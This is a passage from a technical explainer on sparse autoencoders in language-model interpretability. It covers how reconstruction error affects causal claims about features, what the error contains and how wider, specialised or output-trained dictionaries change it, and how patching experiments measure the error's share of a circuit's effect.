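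A small reconstruction error can have a large effect on the output. Suppose that the second entry of the error shrinks from 1 to 0.01 while its weight in the output grows from 3 to 300. The reconstruction is now almost perfect, but that entry still contributes 3 to the output. Cao (2026), in *When Reconstruction Is Not Enough*, proves a general result of this kind for compressed health records that researchers use to adjust for differences between patients. The compression can lose arbitrarily little reconstruction accuracy and still cause arbitrarily large bias. No training objective that uses only the patient records can rule this out, because two worlds with identical records can differ in how those records affect treatment and outcome. In one of Cao's simulations, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 2% of the time after the compression dropped a rare but important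 variable. The standard SAE objective has the same limitation, although the setting is different.

Xia and Bareinboim illustrate the problem with an insurance example. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. An insurer approves a claim with probability 0.9 under plans 1 and 3, but 0.1 under plan 2. An analyst who records plans only as "cheap" or "expensive" can't say how giving someone a cheap plan would affect approval, because the effect depends on which cheap plan they get.

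Their remedy, a projected abstraction, keeps the coarse categories but treats the lost detail as an unobserved variable. An exact intervention in the simple model ("set the plan to cheap") then becomes a random choice among the cheap plans in the detailed one, each with its usual probability in that situation. In the example, 80% of one company's cheap-plan customers have plan 1, so setting the plan to cheap gives them an approval probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The other company's customers have the reverse mix, so their approval probability is 0.26.

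Merging the two cheap plans also changes the causal graph. In the detailed model, the company affects approval only through the plan. After the merge, the company still carries information about which cheap plan a customer has, so the graph needs an extra arrow from company to approval. For an SAE, the corresponding arrow runs from the text to the output, bypassing the features, and a diagram that contains only labelled features omits it.

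"Set the feature to 1.8" is therefore an incomplete instruction. On the counterfactual text, where h = (1, 0), it could mean at least three things:

- Keeping the current error gives (2, 0) and an output of 2.
- Write-back, which deletes the error, gives (1.8, 0) and an output of 1.8.
- A projected abstraction draws an error from those that normally accompany a strength of 1.8. If (0.2, 1) and (0.2, 0) are equally common, the average output is 3.5.

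The last figure predicts the average output when the feature has that strength and whatever usually accompanies it is also present. Part of the prediction comes from the reconstruction error, so the figure doesn't isolate what the feature does.

Building a projected abstraction requires the full detailed model, which scientists rarely have but an SAE researcher can run at will. However, the theory assumes that variables take finitely many values, and feature strengths are continuous. Two texts will almost never have exactly the same strength for every feature, so in practice a researcher would have to draw errors from texts with similar strengths.

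### When groups of features keep their causal meaning

A concept may also be spread over several features. An SAE with a large dictionary can split one feature of a smaller SAE into several more specific ones. A researcher might then treat the group as the model's variable. But another SAE trained on the same layer could divide the concept differently, so an edit to the group might not mean the same thing in both.

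Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, answer a mathematical version of this question. They divide the learned coordinates, which for an SAE are its features, into blocks and assume that each block corresponds to one concept, so that setting a whole block counts as setting its concept. A change of representation keeps every such correspondence intact if it reversibly rearranges the values inside each block and then reorders the coordinates, as long as the researcher keeps track of which coordinates belong to which concept. Any other change breaks at least one correspondence, though others may survive.

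Their counterexample uses two binary variables, x₁ and x₂, that represent two concepts. A new representation stores y₁, which is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match, and y₂, which equals x₂. No information is lost, because y₁ and y₂ together determine x₁. But setting x₁ to 0 now means copying y₂ into y₁ rather than setting one variable to a fixed value, and reading the first concept requires both variables.

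The result is a reason to edit a whole group of features rather than one of its members, because individual coordinates within a group have no guaranteed meaning. Even then, several settings of the group may correspond to the same value of the concept, so the experimenter needs a rule for choosing one. Zaghw and colleagues chose the setting closest to the current one in an experiment with small autoencoders trained on synthetic data. They transferred edits from a reference autoencoder to others trained separately, and the results came close to the correct outputs. Only four of the ten other autoencoders reconstructed the data well enough to be included, and none of the tests used a language model.

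The theorem assumes that blocks correspond exactly to concepts, which is the point in dispute for SAEs. It also requires a reversible change of representation, which feature strengths alone don't provide because they leave out the error. Adding the error as another block doesn't solve the problem, because two SAEs can divide the same content differently between features and error. Suppose a second SAE in the toy model has the same decoder direction but returns half of the first entry. On the original text, its feature has strength 1 and its error is (1, 1). Ablating the feature while keeping the error lowers the weighted-sum output by 1, compared with 1.8 for the original SAE. The effect is smaller because the second SAE leaves more of the content in the error, even though the feature's label and direction are the same. Converting between the two representations mixes the feature and error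 blocks, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply.

### The comparison with measurement error

Statisticians have long studied mediators that they can measure only imperfectly. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* discusses a school programme that aims to prevent substance use partly by increasing students' mindfulness. The researchers can't observe mindfulness directly, so they measure it with a questionnaire. Like the questionnaire score, a feature is an imperfect measure of something researchers can't observe directly, in this case whatever the model uses to represent the concept.

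*Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* reports simulations in which random error in measuring the mediator led conventional methods to underestimate the mediated effect. The missing part then tends to look like a direct effect. An SAE that captures only part of a concept can produce the same pattern. In the toy model, the original SAE attributes −1 of the total effect of −4 to its feature. The second SAE attributes only −0.5 to its feature, which falls from 1 to just 0.5, and leaves −3.5 to the error. The language model and the two texts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from how well each SAE measures the concept.

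The comparison fails on three points. The most important is that measurement error "does not propagate", as *The trouble with triples* puts it. A slip on the questionnaire doesn't change how a student behaves. An SAE's error does propagate, because it is part of the activation.

Second, a statistician normally can't observe the measurement error in an individual score and has to make assumptions about it. An SAE researcher can calculate the reconstruction error exactly at every token, copy it from another text or delete it, so she can test experimentally what the statistician has to assume. She still doesn't know which part of the error, if any, belongs to the concept.

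Third, the standard result about underestimation relies on the errors being unrelated to the exposure. The SAE error can change systematically with the text, as it does in the toy model, so the bias can go either way. In the example based on Makelov and colleagues' work, the feature's apparent effect was 0.5 although the total effect was zero. Researchers therefore can't treat a feature's measured effect as a lower limit on the concept's effect.

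### Does holding the error fixed make the effect clean?

An edit that preserves the reconstruction error avoids this problem, because the two runs then differ only in the edit. Comparing them therefore settles the steering claim for the texts and step sizes tested.

Patching the feature while holding the error fixed doesn't settle the mediation claim, because the error normally changes when the text does. The feature's effect can also depend on which error the experimenter holds fixed. In the toy model with the product, patching the feature lowers the output by 2 with the original text's error but only by 1 with the counterfactual text's error. Both measurements isolate the feature's effect, but neither measures the effect of changing the error alone, which would lower the output by 5.

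Holding the error fixed can invalidate a test of sufficiency. Suppose the error is left intact in every run, including the baseline where all the features are ablated. With the weighted sum, the baseline output on the original text is 3.2 and the full output is 5. The feature restores the entire gap and gets a faithfulness of 1, although nearly two thirds of the output was there without any features. The score therefore measures how much of the dictionary's contribution the chosen features account for, not how much of the behaviour.

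To test the variable claim, an experimenter can make the same change to the feature several times, each time with an error taken from a different text, and compare the effects. With the weighted sum, lowering the feature by 1 always lowers the output by 1, so she can predict the effect of the edit even though she can't predict the output from the feature's strength. With the product, the effect varies with the error, so a description that mentions only the feature would give wrong predictions for some edits. Even an effect that was the same with every error wouldn't prove the variable claim if changing the concept in the text also changed the output through the error. In the toy model, that route carries three quarters of the total effect.

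## What the error contains and how far better dictionaries reduce it

If part of a concept's effect runs through the reconstruction error, training a better dictionary could move that part into labelled features. Whether this works depends on what the error contains. It may contain any of features that the dictionary has not learned, structure that a short sum of directions can't express, and mistakes by the encoder.

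An SAE has a fixed number of features, so it may have none for some directions that the model uses. Editing the existing features leaves concepts without a feature unchanged, which matters most when such a concept is close to the edited one. If a feature represents plural nouns but the information about plural pronouns is in the error, ablating the feature removes only some of the information about grammatical number. A wider dictionary could have a feature for plural pronouns, which an experimenter could then edit too.

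The model may also store information in a form that a sparse sum represents poorly. Engels and colleagues cite earlier work that found circular representations in the language models Mistral and Llama. Suppose a dictionary has eight directions spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, and only one may be active at a time. A point on the circle midway between two directions is 22.5 degrees from each, so the error has length 0.38. More directions shrink this error, but clamping any one of them still moves the activation along a straight line and off the circle. To change this information cleanly, an experimenter has to edit several features together or patch the error as well.

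An encoder mistake occurs when the dictionary has the right direction but the encoder gives it the wrong strength. Ablation then removes only part of the concept's contribution, as in the earlier worked example. The remedy is to estimate the strengths more accurately rather than to add dictionary entries. As a rough check, an experimenter can measure the error's component along dᵢ, although other concepts with overlapping directions also contribute to that component.

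### Comparing the error with random noise

If the error were mostly noise, it might barely affect the later layers. An early experiment in 2024 tested this on GPT-2 small, an older language model with 768-entry activations. The experimenter replaced the residual-stream activations at one layer with either their SAE reconstructions or random vectors that were as far from the originals as the reconstructions were. The experimenter then measured how far the next-token probabilities moved from the original ones, using KL divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical.

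Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. For SAEs trained on the output of attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap in the residual stream did not come from reconstructions having too small a norm. Replacing the activation at a single token still left a gap of more than a factor of two, so errors accumulating over a text don't fully explain it either. Many individual reconstructions produced about as much KL divergence as a typical random vector, but others produced far more.

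The gap does not seem to be a defect peculiar to SAEs, although it first looked like one. It disappeared in follow-up work, summarised by Engels and colleagues, when the substitute vector differed from the original activation along the difference between two randomly chosen activations instead of along a random direction. A likely reason is that most random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions have little to do with what the later layers use, while the difference between two real activations is made up of directions they do use.

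The original ratios therefore show that the error differs from random noise, but not that it is unusually harmful for its size. With write-back, deleting the error is about as disruptive as moving the activation the same distance in a direction that separates two unrelated texts.

### How much of the error a linear map can predict

Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error from the activation. They used published SAEs for three open language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B) and about 247,000 activations. They fitted each prediction on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest.

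They first predicted the error's squared length as a weighted sum of the activation's entries. This typically explained 70% to 95% of the variance, and less in the first and last few layers. They then looked for the matrix B that makes Bh as close as possible to the error itself, with a constant offset that is left out here. This splits the error into two parts:

e = Bh + n

Bh is the linear error and n is the nonlinear error. A linear map can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length. The predictable share of the vector ranges from 15% to 72%, and it falls as SAEs get wider or allow more active features.

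Two simple cases show why the split might be informative. If a dictionary has no feature for h₃, the third entry of h, then the third entry of the error is always h₃, which a linear map predicts exactly. But if an encoder sets values below a threshold to zero and reproduces larger ones correctly, the error equals the signal when the signal is weak and is zero when it is strong, so no linear map predicts the error in both ranges.

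However, the split does not separate missing features from encoder mistakes. An encoder that always returns 90% of the correct strength leaves an error equal to 10% of the signal, which is also linear. Engels and colleagues checked whether B was only reversing such shrinkage. The reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% shorter than the activations, so if B only reversed shrinkage, Bh would point in nearly the same direction as h. The cosine similarity between Bh and h was only about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones.

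#### What happens as the dictionary grows

Earlier scaling studies found that the error shrinks with dictionary width along a power law that levels off above zero. Engels and colleagues investigated why it levels off, using SAEs with an L₀ of about 60 on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. As the dictionaries grew, the linear error shrank while the nonlinear error stayed at a roughly constant share of the variance. The fitted curve for the total error levels off above the nonlinear part, which implies that some linear error would remain even in a very large SAE.

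The floor is an extrapolation from the widths tested, with the number of active features held fixed. In some other layers, the nonlinear part decreased somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. It also falls when the SAE is allowed to use more active features per token. So the result is evidence against relying on width alone, but it doesn't prove that part of the activation can't be captured by any dictionary.

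Wider SAEs also tend to have large errors on the same tokens as narrow ones. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error at each token by a single constant predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's error. If a feature edit gives unclear results on some texts because the error is large, switching to a wider SAE may not help much.

#### Does the nonlinear part matter?

Engels and colleagues took an SAE whose linear and nonlinear errors were about equally large and trained a new SAE on each error to see whether their content differed. The new SAEs left 54% of the variance unexplained in the linear error and 59% in the nonlinear error. Features learned from the linear error were also about five percentage points easier for a language model to explain. These differences suggest that the linear error contains more unlearned features, but they are modest, and the nonlinear error also contained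 some structure that an SAE could learn.

Both parts of the error affect the output. Adding either one to the reconstruction repaired the model's next-token predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. An experimenter therefore can't ignore the nonlinear error just because no feature would ever describe it.

They also tried to reduce the error by replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, which keeps the decoder directions and searches for better feature strengths for each activation, using the same number of active features. This reduced the total FVU by 3% to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Poor estimates of strength therefore seem to cause only a small part of the error in these SAEs, although gradient pursuit may not find the best strengths.

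### When an optimal dictionary leaves a feature out

A real feature can stay in the error even if training works perfectly. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions under which this is stable, meaning that no small change to the existing features would improve the training objective. The objective is the average over tokens of

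‖h − ĥ‖² + 2λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

where the strengths can't be negative, every decoder direction has length 1, and λ sets the price of activating features. The theory assumes that the strengths are the best possible ones, so it leaves out encoder mistakes.

Let a missing feature have direction u, also of length 1, and let s be its strength minus its average strength, with variance σ². For the feature to stay in the error, every dictionary feature i has to satisfy

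(λ ÷ σ²) × min s ≤ −cos(dᵢ, u) ≤ (λ ÷ σ²) × max s

The minimum and maximum cover only tokens where feature i is inactive. If the condition fails, adjusting feature i's strengths to follow the missing feature would improve the objective.

For example, suppose the missing feature has strength 1 on 10% of tokens and 0 on the rest. Then s is either 0.9 or −0.1, and its variance is 0.09. With λ = 0.05, the factor λ ÷ σ² is about 0.56. If the missing feature is sometimes on and sometimes off while feature i is inactive, the cosine between their directions can range from −0.5 to about 0.06. A missing feature that is perpendicular to everything in the dictionary can therefore remain in the error indefinitely, but one whose cosine with feature i is above about 0.06 can't. A higher λ widens the permitted range, so stronger pressure towards sparsity allows more features to stay in the error.

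The condition has a different effect on concepts that form a hierarchy. Dorrell gives the example of a dictionary with a feature for dogs but none for labradors. Whenever the dog feature is inactive, there is no labrador, so s is always −0.1 and the permitted range shrinks to a single value. Perpendicular directions have a cosine of 0, which is outside that range. Dorrell concludes that an optimal dictionary has to absorb some of the labrador direction into the dog feature, however different the two directions are. An edit to "dog" would then also change what the model represents about labradors.

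When a concept varies independently of the dictionary's features, its effect can pass entirely through the error, where it has no label. A more specific version of a labelled concept is more likely to contaminate the labelled feature.

Dorrell checked a related condition, on how features may relate to each other, in an SAE for GPT-2 small. On the kind of text used in training, it held for all 14 million pairs formed by about 3,700 features, but it failed for some pairs on French and German Wikipedia and on code. The condition on the error also failed on code, most clearly for features that fire on whitespace in code but on formatting or raw bytes in ordinary web text. An FVU measured on web text may therefore be of little use for an experiment on code, and experimenters should measure it again on their own prompts.

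The conditions are necessary but not sufficient for a good dictionary. They apply to the basic objective above, but many current SAEs use TopK or JumpReLU, which control sparsity differently.

### Wider and more specialised dictionaries

In Dorrell's theory, adding a feature to the dictionary can improve the objective as long as the error at some token is longer than λ. In principle, enough features will therefore bring the error down to λ or less at every token.

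The drawback of a larger dictionary is that its features become narrower. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are both active with strength 1. The sparsity penalty counts a total strength of 2. A single feature pointing halfway between them gives the same reconstruction with a strength of 1.41, so adding a dedicated entry for the combination lowers the penalty. With unlimited width, an optimal dictionary can have a separate entry for every data point. It would leave almost no error, but its features would correspond to individual activations instead of concepts that recur across texts.

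This limit is consistent with the floor that Engels and colleagues found, because they studied trained SAEs of practical size with a fixed L₀, whereas the theory allows the dictionary to grow with the dataset. Together, the two results suggest that widening the dictionary reduces the error slowly at first and, if taken far enough, reduces it in a way that makes single features less useful to edit. Ablating one narrow feature may have little effect because its neighbours still represent most of the concept.

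An alternative is to use the available entries for the texts that matter. Engels and colleagues note that, in the study by Templeton and colleagues, a concept's frequency predicted whether an SAE had a feature for it. Leaving out a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens adds little to the average training error. If a specialised training set raises the rate to once in 1,000 tokens, leaving the concept out adds a hundred times as much. Training or fine-tuning an SAE on such a set should therefore move rare concepts out of the error and into features.

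A specialised dictionary is expected to reduce error only in its own domain. With the same number of entries, it has fewer left for everything else, so its error on ordinary text will tend to be larger. This is a serious drawback for write-back, but less so for error-preserving edits.

SAE features at other layers explain a small part of the error. The residual stream is a running sum, so Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions of its earlier parts to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. These predicted 6% to 10% of the total error and 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. The SAE's own reconstruction at layer 20 predicted half of the nonlinear error, partly because the error is computed from that reconstruction.

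Residualised SAEs are designed for several layers at once. Poduval and colleagues found in *ReSAE* that much of the content overlaps across these layers. These figures suggest that the overlap still leaves about nine tenths of the error at a later layer unexplained.

### Training on the model's output

Standard training ignores how later layers use an activation. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) instead train an SAE to preserve the model's output. They insert the reconstruction into the model, run the remaining layers, and minimise the KL divergence from the original next-token probabilities, together with a sparsity penalty. The language model's weights stay fixed.

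At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, inserting an end-to-end SAE increased the model's cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of next-token prediction error, less than 45% as much as inserting a standard SAE with the same L₀. The table shows three SAEs that reduce prediction quality by similar amounts. The last one is also trained to reproduce the original activations at all later layers.

| Training target | Active features per token (L₀) | Features in use | Increase in loss |
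|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at layer 6 | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-trained SAE needs far fewer active features for the same loss, but it reconstructs the activations much less accurately at layer 6 and every later layer. Its error is therefore larger, but deleting that error changes the output less.

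The toy model from the previous sections shows why this is a problem for causal claims. Its activation is (2, 1) and its output is h₁ + 3h₂ = 5. An SAE that returned (5, 0) would preserve the output, because its error of (−3, 1) contributes −3 + 3 = 0. But the original model gets 3 of its 5 from the second entry, while the reconstruction gets all 5 from the first. Deleting the error has no effect only because the reconstruction's larger first entry makes up for the missing second entry.

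Braun and colleagues recognised this risk, so they added the version that also matches later activations. Its reconstruction errors in the final layers were close to those of the standard SAE, and it kept most of the gain in sparsity. They also report that features from the purely output-trained version are not robust across random seeds. If retraining the same SAE gives different features, there is less reason to think that any one of them is a variable the model uses. The version that also matches later activations is safer for studying mechanisms, although both versions take 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as a standard SAE.

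A transcoder approximates the computation of one component, usually the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, rather than reconstructing an activation. It predicts the component's output from its input through a sparse list of features, and its error is the true output minus the predicted output. This error can contain information that was easy to find in the input but that the transcoder failed to transform correctly. A transcoder can link features before and after a computation, but its error still leaves an unlabelled path. Adding a feature's change to the component's true output preserves this error, as it does for an SAE.

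### When removing the error improves predictions

In most experiments, replacing an activation with its reconstruction makes predictions worse. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report that it makes them better. For each token, they compute the gradient of the next token's log probability with respect to the activation at each candidate layer. They use this gradient to estimate how much each layer's activation contributes to the prediction, and select the layer with the highest score. They then train a single TopK SAE on the selected activations and write each reconstruction back to the layer its activation came from.

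On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with 64 active features, write-back lowered the cross-entropy loss by about 0.20 compared with the unmodified model. A TopK SAE at a fixed layer raised it by 0.10. Write-back also lowered the loss on three other models, by 0.12 to 1.15.

Zeng and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the SAE leaves out. They split the error at each token into a part parallel to the gradient and a part orthogonal (perpendicular) to it, and added each to the reconstruction:

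| Activation passed on | Cross-entropy loss | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 3.778 | – |
| Reconstruction plus parallel part | 3.667 | −0.111 |
| Reconstruction plus orthogonal part | 4.108 | +0.330 |

Adding both parts restores the original activation and raises the loss by about 0.20. This is close to 0.22, the sum of the separate changes, so the two parts act almost independently. The average cosine similarity between the error and the gradient was about 0.01 in absolute value, so the part parallel to the gradient is typically around a hundredth as long as the whole error. Even so, its effect is a third as large as that of the rest of the error.

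The orthogonal part of the error clearly influences the output, although its influence here is harmful on average. A very small step orthogonal to a token's gradient leaves the log probability of the next token unchanged, but adding the full orthogonal part has a larger effect than adding the parallel part. The full step is long enough for the model's response to become nonlinear, and a change at one token can also affect predictions at later tokens, which that token's gradient doesn't cover. Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the parts in quarter steps and when they defined the parallel part using up to four directions instead of one.

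#### Does the true next token explain the gain?

The method appears flawed because it selects layers using the true next token, which the model is supposed to predict. The choice of layer might therefore leak information about that token.

Zeng and colleagues tested whether layer selection leaked information about the true token by retraining the whole system with the model's own most likely token in its place. The loss still fell by 0.206, compared with 0.197 when the true token was used. That difference is within the variation between training runs, so leakage doesn't explain the result. Layer selection alone doesn't explain it either, because write-back raised the loss by 0.081 when they applied the same selection rule to SAEs trained separately for each layer.

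The table shows where the effect lies, but the split still depends on the true token, which defines the gradient. That token is unknown while generating text, so no one could improve predictions by keeping only the helpful parallel part of the error.

A breakdown by token suggests a more ordinary explanation for the gain, which is that the reconstruction makes the model more confident in what it already predicts. This lowers the average loss when enough of those predictions are right. With selection by the true token, the loss fell by 0.438 where the original model's top prediction was correct and rose by 0.144 where it was wrong. Selection by the predicted token gave nearly the same pattern. Comparing the reconstruction with an original model whose output probabilities had been sharpened by a similar amount would show how much of the gain comes from higher confidence alone.

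A lower loss does not make the reconstruction more faithful either. ScopeSAE's outputs were further from the original model's than those of the fixed-layer TopK SAE, with a KL divergence of 495 against 109 on the paper's scale. Its normalised reconstruction error was also higher (0.24 against 0.13). When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to match the original output, the KL divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared. For causal claims about the original model, better predictions are as much a departure from its behaviour as worse ones.

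This affects how to read the paper's steering test, which uses write-back and compares the edited response with the original model's. For features associated with helpful answers, a language model rated the edited response better in 62.5% of cases after amplification and 35.0% after suppression. Both edits delete the error, so the deletion can't easily explain the difference between these two results. It could explain part of the results for the fixed-layer TopK SAE, where the edited response usually lost after both edits, winning in 26% of cases after amplification and 34% after suppression.

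### How a smaller error can come from worse features

A small reconstruction error does not guarantee that each feature stands for one concept. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that training can reduce the error by mixing concepts together when L₀ is lower than the number of concepts typically present at once.

Suppose an SAE can activate only one feature per token, and there are two concepts, A and B, with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Three quarters of tokens contain both concepts, with activation (1, 1), and the rest contain only A, with activation (1, 0). A correct dictionary has separate features for A and B. It can reproduce only one of them on tokens that contain both, which leaves a squared error of 1 on those tokens and an average of 0.75 over all tokens. A single mixed feature with direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces (1, 1) exactly. Its best reconstruction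 of tokens with only A is (0.5, 0.5), which leaves a squared error of 0.5 on those tokens and an average of 0.125 over all tokens.

A researcher might label the mixed feature "A", because A is present whenever it fires. Ablating it on a token with both concepts removes both, so she would credit A with B's effect as well as its own. In the correct dictionary, ablating A's feature removes only A, and B remains in the error. The mixed dictionary has the smaller error because B has moved from the error into the feature labelled "A". Holding the error fixed during the edit doesn't help, because B is now inside the feature.

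Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on synthetic activations, for which they knew the correct features. Their larger dataset had 50 features, with 11 active at a time on average. An SAE trained with an L₀ of 11 recovered the correct features. An SAE trained with an L₀ of 5 learned mixtures of them, but its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary under the same limit. They also prove that when L₀ is too low, the correct dictionary isn't a local optimum, so training that starts from the correct features will move away from them.

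The mixing gives features a positive component of concepts that tend to occur with their own, and a negative component of concepts that tend not to. In one of the paper's examples, a "French poetry" feature could include a negative component of "Harry Potter". Clamping that feature to a high value would push the activation away from Harry Potter, and the opposite of the Harry Potter direction may not correspond to anything the model uses.

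An L₀ that is too high also causes mixing, but less severely in these experiments. Many features were still correct, whereas an L₀ that was too low affected all of them. SAEs that started with too many active features and gradually reached the correct number learned the right dictionary, but those that started with too few did not fully recover.

No one knows the correct features of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions, which should rise when many features contain parts of the same concepts. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, it rose sharply once L₀ fell below about 200. Classifiers that used a few SAE features to detect known concepts also performed best with SAEs near that L₀. Many publicly available SAEs have an L₀ below 100. The similarity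 measure is more useful for ruling out L₀ values that are too low than for finding the best one, because for some SAEs it hardly changes over a wide range of L₀.

This also complicates the scaling results of Engels and colleagues, whose main comparison used SAEs with an L₀ of about 60. If that is too low for Gemma 2 9B, the limit on active features, rather than the structure of the activations, could cause part of the floor they found. They also found that the nonlinear error shrinks as L₀ rises, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it, since allowing more active features would probably reduce the error either way.

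Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixed features help explain why steering with SAEs often gives disappointing results. Their experiments measured reconstruction and classification, not steering, so this remains a conjecture. A direct test would be to steer towards the same concepts with SAEs trained at different values of L₀, keeping the length of the added vector the same.

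## Measuring how much of an effect passes through the error

Measuring the error's share of an effect takes two patched runs per pair of texts for a single layer. For a whole circuit, it takes two faithfulness scores, one with the error nodes and one without.

### Setting up the runs

The two texts in a pair should differ only in the concept under study, and their tokens should line up. Marks and colleagues used pairs of sentence openings that differ only in the grammatical number of the subject. The openings include "The parents" and "The athlete that the managers like", where the model has to ignore the plural "managers" and choose a singular verb. They set some pairs aside to test each circuit on sentences they hadn't used to find it.

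The output metric is again the difference between the log probabilities of the two verb forms. The subtraction cancels any change that multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, such as a drop in the probability of all verbs by the same proportion.

The experimenter runs the SAE on both texts and saves the feature strengths and errors, z and e for the original text and z′ and e′ for the other. She then inserts the SAE into the model so that the later layers receive the reconstruction plus the saved error.

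Two mixed runs, one with z′ and e and the other with z and e′, complete the four-run split described earlier. Covering all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, one layer at a time, takes only 54 runs per pair, so a researcher has no reason to approximate the effect of the whole error.

### Estimating thousands of effects at once

Ranking individual features takes far more compute. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) spliced SAEs into every layer of Gemma-2-2B and found that about 10,700 to 31,100 features per example differed in strength between the two texts. Exact patching would need a separate run for each feature.

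The formula for attribution patching, which avoids those runs, is

estimated effect of a = ∇ₐm · (a′ − a)

Here a is a node's value on the original text and a′ is its value on the other text. The gradient ∇ₐm is the rate at which the metric changes as the node moves away from a. For a feature, the formula multiplies two numbers. For an error node, it takes the dot product of two vectors. Two forward passes give the values and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so the calculation takes three passes however many nodes there are.

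This straight-line estimate can be very inaccurate. Suppose the later layers of the toy model compute h₁ + 3h₂². The output is still 5 for the original activation (2, 1) and 1 for the counterfactual activation (1, 0). Patching only the error lowers the output from 5 to 2, an effect of −3, but attribution patching gives −6 because the slope at h₂ = 1 is 6. In the other direction, changing the error from its counterfactual value to its original one raises the output by 3, but attribution patching estimates no effect because the slope at h₂ = 0 is zero.

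Integrated gradients reduces this problem by averaging the slope at N points between the two values:

estimated effect of a = (1/N) × Σₖ ∇ₐm(aₖ) · (a′ − a), with aₖ = a′ + (k/N)(a − a′) and k = 0, 1, …, N − 1

With N = 10, the value Marks and colleagues used, the two estimates in the example become −2.7 and +3.3. The method takes more computation because nodes that influence one another need separate passes. The number of passes grows with N and with the number of successive layers, so ten points and 26 layers need roughly 260 forward and backward passes. Li and Subramani use a less computationally intensive version that moves the token embeddings from one text to the other in five steps and averages every node's gradient along the way.

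Marks and colleagues found that attribution patching was accurate for most features and errors, but it underestimated effects in the early residual stream and in the first layer's MLP (its feed-forward part). They therefore used integrated gradients in their experiments.

Attribution patching also can't detect interactions. Let g be the gradient of m with respect to the whole activation h. The estimate for feature i is (g · dᵢ)(z′ᵢ − zᵢ), and the estimate for the error is g · (e′ − e). The estimates for all the features and the error add up to exactly g · (h′ − h), with no interaction term. In the toy model with the output h₁ + 3h₂ + h₁h₂, the estimates are −2 for the feature and −5 for the error. Each is correct on its own, but they add up to −7, while the true total is −6. Gradient estimates are useful for choosing which features to examine, but any reported percentage should come from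 exact runs.

### Removing error nodes from a circuit

The four runs show how the layer responds to a change of text. Marks and colleagues tested whether a set of features is enough for a behaviour by computing faithfulness for circuits with and without error nodes. They studied Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and Gemma-2-2B, using SAEs for the residual stream and for each layer's attention and MLP outputs. They kept every node whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold and set the others to their average values at that token position. Lowering the threshold produced larger circuits.

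With error nodes included, feature circuits of about 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and circuits of about 500 did so in Gemma-2-2B. Neuron circuits needed about 1,500 and 50,000 nodes, respectively, to account for half. This comparison favours the feature circuits, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because an error node counts as one node although it holds 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B.

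They therefore repeated the test without error nodes. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage. Removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted both models and limited the faithfulness that even large circuits could reach.

The architecture probably explains this. An attention or MLP output is only one layer's addition to the residual stream, so information that its SAE misses may still reach later layers by another route. The residual stream itself contains everything that earlier layers have passed on, so whatever its SAE's features miss can reach later layers only through the error. Losses can also build up across layers. If each of 26 layers independently lost 5% of a signal, only about 26% would remain. The true loss may grow more slowly, since Poduval and colleagues found that replacing several layers does much less damage than the separate losses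 suggest.

Ablating only a few features also eliminated the models' performance on the task, even when every error stayed in place. Because removing either the features or the errors can destroy the behaviour, a single percentage for "the error's share" is misleading.

These scores cover only the later two thirds of each circuit, because nodes in early layers mostly respond to particular words, which differ between the sentences used to find the circuit and those used to test it. The circuits that Marks and colleagues drew and labelled by hand are also much smaller than the ones that account for most of the performance. For agreement across a relative clause, as in "The athlete that the managers like", they chose 86 nodes for Pythia-70M and 223 for Gemma-2-2B. Both circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

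### Averages that hide failures

A circuit can work well on some prompts and fail on others with the same structure. Researchers who repeated the relative-clause experiment on Gemma-2-2B calculated faithfulness separately for each prompt. They describe their results as preliminary and partial. Many scores were far outside the range from 0 to 1, mostly on prompts where the full model hardly preferred the correct verb. On such prompts, m(M) and m(∅) are both close to zero, so the formula divides by a very small number.

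The researchers then kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the full model's metric exceeded 4. For one circuit of about 1,000 nodes, average faithfulness fell from 0.833 to 0.526. Few scores were near that average, because the circuit worked on about half of the prompts and failed almost completely on the other half.

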